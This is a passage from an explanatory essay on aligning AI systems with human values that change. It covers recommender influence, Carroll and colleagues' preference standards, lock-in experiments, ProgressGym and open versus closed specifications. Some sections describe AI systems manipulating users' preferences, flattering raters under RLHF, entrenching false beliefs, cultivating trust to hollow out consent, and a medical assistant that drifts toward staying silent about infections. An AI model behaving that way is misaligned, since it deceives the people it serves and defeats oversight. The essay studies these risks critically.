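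| Preferences used | Shows nothing, two steps | Shows it, two steps | Shows it, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0 | −200 | −300 |
| Current at each step | 0 | 0 | +100 |
| Final | 0 | +200 | +300 |

Over two steps, showing nothing is best by Bob's initial preferences, and showing the content twice is best by his final ones. The two options are equally good if each step is judged by the preferences Bob has at the time, because he dislikes the first showing as much as he likes the second. With a third step, showing the content is better than showing nothing by this standard too.

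Each of these standards resembles an existing method. A recommender that learns from clicks gets its reward from users' current preferences. A developer who learns a person's reward function once and then optimises for it over a long interaction uses that person's initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to using final preferences, because people judge an answer after reading it. This can reward a model for flattering them or hiding problems.

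Initial preferences seem safest in Bob's case only because he started without the conspiracy theories. If he already believed them when the system learned his preferences, then to serve those preferences it would keep him a believer and persuade him again if he changed his mind. Serving initial preferences can also lead a system to change someone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

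You can't tell from the scores alone whether an influence is good. Suppose an app persuades someone to exercise, and they hate the first session but love the later ones. The scores could be the same as Bob's, but most people would approve of the app's influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of a case may not be enough to settle which preferences should count.

### The dilemma

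The difficulty can be laid out in six premises:

1. People's values change while a system serves them.
2. Some of these changes are improvements and others are not.
3. The system's behaviour affects which changes happen.
4. If developers optimise a system for people's old values, it does best by acting on them, and perhaps by keeping people attached to them, even when people have good reason to give them up.
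5. If developers optimise it for people's new values, it may do best by giving them values that are easy to satisfy.
6. Data about people's preferences don't show which changes are improvements.

Developers therefore can't avoid both entrenching old values and shaping new ones just by choosing whether to satisfy people's earlier or later preferences. They also have to judge which kinds of influence on those values are acceptable.

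There is good evidence that AI systems can influence people. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. This change was the reverse of Bob's. In another experiment, even GPT-4, now an old model, was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4% of the time when it had basic information about the person it was addressing.

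Whether influencing people increases a system's total reward depends on how far ahead the system optimises. In Bob's case, it does from the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two possible cognitive states and a one-way change between them. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that maximises current preferences over a long enough period will cause the change. Shortening the period doesn't always help, because a recommender that considers only the next click may recommend clickbait, which loses users' trust later.

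A system with an incentive to influence people won't necessarily find a way to do it, and the dilemma doesn't rule out acceptable assistance. Carroll and colleagues observe that people usually manage to help others whose preferences change, even without a complete theory of how.

### Experiments on entrenchment

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, investigated whether feedback between people and language models could entrench false beliefs. In their mathematical model, users combine their own evidence with an AI system's opinion, but the system formed that opinion from theirs. Users therefore count their own evidence again as if it were new. With N − 1 users, the group becomes certain to settle on a false belief if:

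(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here λ₁ is the weight the system gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the system's. With 100 users and both weights at 0.09, the product of the number of users and the two weights is 0.81, and the group eventually finds the truth. If both weights rise to 0.11, the product is 1.21 and early errors overwhelm later evidence. A service with millions of users does not necessarily cross the threshold, because the weight on each person's opinion may fall as the group grows.

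Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with views on one of four controversial topics. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which summarised the group's views back to them. The group ended near an extreme on all four topics. On one of them, opinions started in two camps and were tightly concentrated after 200 rounds. The copies were told how far to trust the authority and received no new evidence about the topics, so the simulation shows how entrenchment could happen but not how often it does.

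The evidence from people is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between 167,062 users and older GPT models, and measured the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Diversity fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The trend also turned downwards at each of the three version changes they could test. A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for factors such as language. All six of its measures suggested that new versions reduced diversity, but only two results were statistically significant.

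A narrower range of concepts isn't the same as a fixed false belief, and Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The 2026 results on assistants that hold users to their past come from simulation, so they don't supply the missing evidence.

*ProgressGym* tests whether AI systems can keep up with changing values. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues trained 18 language models on text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century and used them as stand-ins for people of each period. One test measures how closely an AI system follows these people's values from century to century. Another measures how well it predicts later values. In a third test, the system's answers also train the simulated people, so the system can speed up or delay historical change.

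The scoring favours values closer to those of later centuries, so a century in which values got worse would still count as progress. The stand-ins also began as Llama 3 models, which had learned from modern text before any from the thirteenth century. A system might therefore score well by using hints of the present that no medieval person could have given it.

### Proposed ways out

A system that is uncertain about what people value can ask before acting, which helps if Bob's values are fixed and the system doesn't yet know them. But his values may change. If the system assigns probability p to Bob really preferring conspiracy content, showing it over two steps has an expected score of 400p − 200. At p = 0.3 the score is −80, so the system doesn't show it. If Bob then sees some of this content elsewhere and asks for more, the system may raise p to 0.8, which makes the expected score +120.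 It has treated a new preference as evidence about an old one. If the system can create such evidence itself, its uncertainty doesn't prevent it from doing so. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a weighted combination of a person's past, present and future values, but someone still has to choose the weights.

Limits on influence avoid some of this. Carroll and colleagues define influence as the difference between how a person's preferences change with the system and how they would have changed if it had done nothing. The hospital could estimate this difference by using its model on only half the wards. Suppose that after a year, doctors on those wards would accept 35 missed infections per 1,000 patients and doctors on the others would accept 24. That gap would suggest that the model influenced the doctors who used it, but it wouldn't show that the influence was bad, since they may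 have learned how much harm false alarms do.

The strictest limit would forbid all influence. Carroll and colleagues find that in most of their examples, a system that serves people's current preferences under this limit has only one optimal behaviour, which is to do nothing. They also propose a rule called ParetoUD, which permits influence only if the system's behaviour scores at least as well as inaction by every set of preferences the person has or could come to have. Among the permitted options, the system chooses one for which no alternative scores better by one set of preferences without scoring worse by another. The rule forbids conspiracy content because the original Bob would rate it below inaction. Suppose the recommender could offer a course on checking sources, which scores +10 by Bob's original preferences and +1 by a conspiracy theorist's. The rule permits the course, but if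 the conspiracy theorist would score it at −5, the recommender can't offer it, even to the original Bob. The rule therefore protects people from harmful influence, but it can also prevent the correction of a mistaken view because someone holding that view would object. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful in many cases.

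People can also judge how a change came about. Bob might accept changing his mind after reading good evidence, but not because an app kept showing him videos. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot directly express preferences about how preferences change. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that these preferences are values too, so people will disagree about them. That is true, but people who disagree about a result often accept the same procedure for reaching one, as in elections. A more serious problem seems to be that a system could influence whether people approve of the procedure, so they should decide before the system has had a chance to change their minds.

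The most familiar remedy is for people to keep revising the system, but Carroll and colleagues warn that retraining may not undo entrenchment. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he will ask the next version for more conspiracy theories. A teachable system can still have this problem, because it can accept every correction while influencing which corrections people make.

Revision works better when people have to give reasons. Suppose a hospital committee considers raising the limit on missed infections from 25 to 35. If the reason is that a new drug makes late treatment less dangerous, the committee can check the evidence. If staff have merely grown used to more misses, it should keep the old limit. It could also consult patients and doctors from wards without the model.

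### The case against closed specifications

Spizzirri argues that periodic revision isn't enough for highly autonomous systems. He calls a specification closed if the objective a system optimises and the concepts through which it interprets values stay fixed, even if its weights keep changing. Even hourly retraining would leave the target fixed between updates. Under an open specification, the system's continuing interaction with people could revise both the objective and the concepts.

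The argument combines three difficulties. First, facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to value, a point that goes back to the philosopher David Hume. Second, values such as liberty and equality can conflict without any common scale for ranking them, as Isaiah Berlin argued. Third, advanced AI changes the world in ways that change what value words mean. For example, a system may learn to get users' consent before it acts, when "consent" means that they say yes. Later, users may say yes to almost anything because the system has cultivated their trust. "Consent" could then mean either approval or unmanipulated approval, much as "infected" became ambiguous when the hospital bought a more sensitive test.

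According to Spizzirri, the usual remedies undermine each other. Collecting more data on people's choices doesn't help much if the choices reflect conflicts that have no single solution. Keeping several separate objectives avoids having to measure them on a common scale, but their meanings may change. New data can help with this problem, but people may still express their preferences in the old categories.

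These steps give good reason to doubt that a fixed target will stay right as the world changes. They don't prove that every closed method must fail, and Spizzirri accepts that someone might invent one that works. He predicts that no closed system will remain robustly aligned as it becomes more capable and autonomous, but calls this "an empirical wager, not a logical certainty". The paper cites 2025 experiments in which models with tools and more autonomy misbehaved more than ordinary tests had suggested. Those results are consistent with the prediction, but the experiments had no open system for comparison, so they can't show that closure caused the misbehavior.

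Hume's and Berlin's problems apply to open specifications too, as Spizzirri concedes. A fixed rule can also refer to something that changes. For example, the wording of "Respect the limit that the hospital's committee has currently approved" can stay the same while the limit changes with the committee's decisions. The committee's procedure might become outdated, but people can revise it without letting the AI system revise its own concept of a limit. A fixed rule can also protect people from a bad change, for example by forbidding a system to redefine consent as whatever its users have become used to.

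An open specification also leads back to the dilemma, because the system would form its values through contact with people whose values it can influence. Spizzirri lists manipulation and drift among the risks, but argues that people could observe and correct them, as they do in children's moral development. This is also a prediction, and a very capable system, unlike a young child, may understand the world better than the people who supervise it. Spizzirri considers a closed specification often adequate for bounded tools that people monitor from outside, and the hospital's infection model is such a tool.

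### AI systems whose own aims develop

A 2022 workshop paper, *Alignment as a Dynamic Process*, considers changes in the AI system's aims rather than in people's. It argues that there is a substantial probability that the aims of an artificial general intelligence would change fundamentally during its lifetime. Developers could not then align it just by choosing the right aims in advance. They would have to design a "meta-function" that guides its developing aims to an equilibrium in which its behaviour fits human values.

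A system's aims can develop even if people's values never change. A system with one permanent aim, such as satisfying its user's current wishes, may behave differently every day because those wishes change. Goal misgeneralisation differs from both cases because the system learns the wrong goal in training and may keep it unchanged.

The meta-function would be a kind of specification too, so it could have the faults that developers hoped to avoid in a fixed set of aims. Reaching an equilibrium would not show that the meta-function had worked. Suppose a medical assistant's aims develop according to how satisfied doctors are, and the doctors gradually learn to like an assistant that rarely interrupts them. Its aims could settle on keeping quiet, which would satisfy the doctors but not the patients whose infections it didn't mention. If people's values keep changing, an equilibrium that suits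 them today may also stop suiting them later. The designers would therefore need a way to disturb the equilibrium, and a reason for doing so that didn't come only from the people the assistant had already influenced.
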